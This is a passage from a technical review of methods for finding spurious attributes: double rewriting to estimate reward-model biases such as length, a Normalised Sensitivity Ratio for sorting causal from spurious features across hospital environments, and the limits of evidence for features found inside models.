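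- The attribute was helpfulness, which should raise the score by the same amount however strongly it goes along with complexity in the data. The plain difference grew with the association, while the estimates from rewriting stayed nearly constant.

In the extreme case of the length test, there are no short positive reviews to compare with the long ones, so there is no overlap. Rewriting reviews solves this by producing short positive ones.

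On real reward models, the plain difference gave much larger effect estimates than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. *RATE* concludes that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. One NCSOFT model was built to correct several biases in an earlier reward model, including a preference for length. The double-rewriting estimates suggest that it improved less than it seemed to, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

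The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from an online question-and-answer dataset with their scores, which show where the difference comes from. One untidy answer about the history of shooting games scores 0.117, its longer rewrite scores 0.155, and the version GPT-4o then shortened scores 0.147. Most of the gain remained after the shortening, so it came from the tidying and not from the length. Averaged over all eight answers, the effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they fit the paper's explanation.

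Length is also hard to test with this method. Making an answer longer always changes something else, because the extra words add content. If GPT-4o adds useful facts when it lengthens an answer and cuts padding when it shortens one, the side effects depend on the direction and no longer cancel. Some other attributes don't apply to every text. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the final version asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

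Double rewriting would be a useful addition to *UNMASK*. GPT-4o could remove a pattern from a sentence pair and then put it back, and the method could compare the classifier's predictions for the two rewritten versions. This would cancel the influence of GPT-4o's general style, but not a change of meaning that happened only when the pattern was removed.

*RATE* does not say whether a preference for length would be a fault. That depends on the other effect in the table, which is the effect of length on the people whose preferences the reward model is supposed to predict. If they prefer the longer version of an answer, the reward model should too.

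### Comparing a model's sensitivity across environments

Rewriting needs a program that can change one attribute of an input. In a table of numbers, such as hospital records, one can swap the values directly. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) uses such swaps to sort a trained model's features into causal and spurious ones. Its score needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals, with one as the reference.

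For each feature j and each other environment e, they replace the feature's value in every record with a random value from the reference environment. The sensitivity S is the average size of the change in the model's output:

S_j(e) = average of | f(x with feature j replaced) − f(x) |

The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR) is the variance of these sensitivities across environments, divided by their squared mean:

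NSR_j = Var_e[ S_j(e) ] / ( Mean_e[ S_j(e) ] )²

A score of zero is supposed to indicate a causal feature, and a positive score a spurious one. Here are three invented features, with hospital A as the reference:

| Feature | S for hospital B | S for C | S for D | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Scanner reading | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Scanner reading, with ten times the weight in the model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |

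The method needs at least three environments, because two give only one sensitivity, and a single number has no variance. The other environments must also differ from the reference by unequal amounts. If the scanner at B reads 1 unit too high and the one at C reads 1 unit too low, both are equally far from A, and the score is zero again. In simulations, changing the shifts from 1 and −1 to 1 and −0.4 improved the method from roughly chance performance to perfect separation.

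Vlontzos and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the score is zero for every causal feature and positive for every spurious one. In a linear model, replacing a feature's value changes the output by the feature's weight times the change in value. The sensitivity is therefore

S_j(e) = |w_j| × (average distance between a value from e and a value from the reference)

The weight appears squared in both the numerator and the denominator of the NSR, so it cancels, leaving only how much the average distance varies between environments. The proof assumes that causal features have the same distribution in every environment, so their average distance is constant. It also assumes that spurious features shift between environments, so their average distance varies.

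Because of the cancellation, the score detects a spurious feature even if its weight is small, which Vlontzos and colleagues count as an advantage. But the score also provides almost no information about the particular model. Two linear models get the same score for the scanner reading even if one depends on it heavily and the other gives it a weight of 0.001. The score uses only the distributions of the feature, so one could compute it without a model or labels. Five types of model, including neural networks and decision trees, ranked the features in broadly similar ways, as one would expect of a score that mostly describes the data. The mean sensitivity does describe the model, so it would be sensible to report it beside the ratio.

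The score does not measure the effect on the label either. It tests whether a feature's distribution shifts, and the assumptions turn the answer into a verdict. Where they fail, the verdict can be wrong in both directions:

- A causal feature that shifts looks spurious. If one hospital has older patients than another, and age affects the outcome, the score flags age. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest checking beforehand that the supposed causal features are stable.
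- A spurious feature that does not shift looks causal. Their opening example is a hospital model that relies on the day of the week, because severe cases were concentrated at weekends at the hospital where it was trained. If every hospital admits patients evenly through the week, the day has the same distribution everywhere and a score of zero. What changes between the hospitals is its association with the outcome.

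Syn-Text has the same problem. Half of its sentences have a light genre at every κ, so the score for genre would be zero in a linear model, even though genre's association with the label changes with κ.

Another difficulty is that when the shifts are small compared with the ordinary spread of the feature, the score scales with the fourth power of their size, so halving the shifts divides the score by 16.

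The method performed much worse on real data than in simulations. Vlontzos and colleagues tested it on two years of records from a bicycle hire scheme, which they divided by month into five environments. They counted eight of the twelve features as causal, including temperature and hour of the day, and the other four as spurious, including season and day of the week. They report that the method recovered six of the eight causal features, with a "Precision@7" of 0.75.

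These two figures do not match. Precision@7 is the share of causal features among the seven the method ranks most likely to be causal. Six out of seven would be 0.86, while 0.75 is 5.25 out of seven, which is possible only because the figure is an average over four kinds of shift. A random ranking would get 8/12, or 0.67, which is about 4.7 out of seven. The method therefore found about half a causal feature more than guessing would. Lasso, the baseline it outperformed by 17 points, scored 0.58, which is worse than guessing.

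A significance test reportedly classified ten of the twelve features correctly, with four false negatives and no false positives. These figures are inconsistent, since four errors would leave only eight correct.

The choice of environments may explain the weak result. The environments were different months, and average temperature differed by 6 to 9 °C between them. Temperature is on the list of causal features, but it should look spurious to the method because its distribution changes between environments. Day of the week is on the spurious list, but it should look causal because its distribution hardly changes from month to month. On a second dataset, about wine quality, the best version had a Precision@7 of 0.57, compared with an expected 0.55 from guessing.

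### Features found inside a model

Researchers also look for unrecorded attributes in a model's internal states, for example with sparse autoencoders. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims about such features often go beyond the evidence. They distinguish three levels of evidence, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Finding | What it supports | What it does not support |
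|---|---|---|
| An internal state predicts refusal | One can read refusal off this layer | This layer produces refusal |
| Changing the state changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the mechanism of refusal, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
| For one prompt, a change to the state would have led to refusal | The claim about that prompt | The same claim about other prompts |

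The associations *UNMASK* finds in the data are evidence of the first kind, and its edits provide evidence of the second. The edits show that removing a pattern changes the classifier's average prediction on sentences like those in the test, but the classifier may respond differently to other kinds of text.

A sparse autoencoder learns features that compactly reconstruct a model's internal states, but this does not establish that they are the only possible features. Researchers often have a language model write a description of each feature, such as "formal tone", and then check whether the description predicts when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful prediction does not confirm what the feature does in the model, and that such descriptions can score well even for random structure.

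A discovered feature may also be a mixture of attributes. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can determine from those data which of the two it has found. The same would happen with dialect and mood at κ = 1. Mixtures are a particular danger when looking for spurious attributes, because they could combine a spurious attribute with a causal one. Such a mixture would have a nonzero effect on the label, so it would look causal, and penalizing it would suppress the causal attribute along with the spurious one.

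Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which attributes the available data can separate. One method they describe learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown ways. It provably recovers the attributes that vary, though not their order or scale, but it also needs pairs in which the sentiment changes and the topic stays the same.

Patterns written as code avoid the problem of naming, since the code defines exactly what the attribute is. However, *UNMASK* cannot find topics, styles or anything else that cannot be expressed in a line of Python. It can detect the word "idiot" or a long hypothesis, but it would probably miss dialect, which depends on spelling, grammar and vocabulary together.
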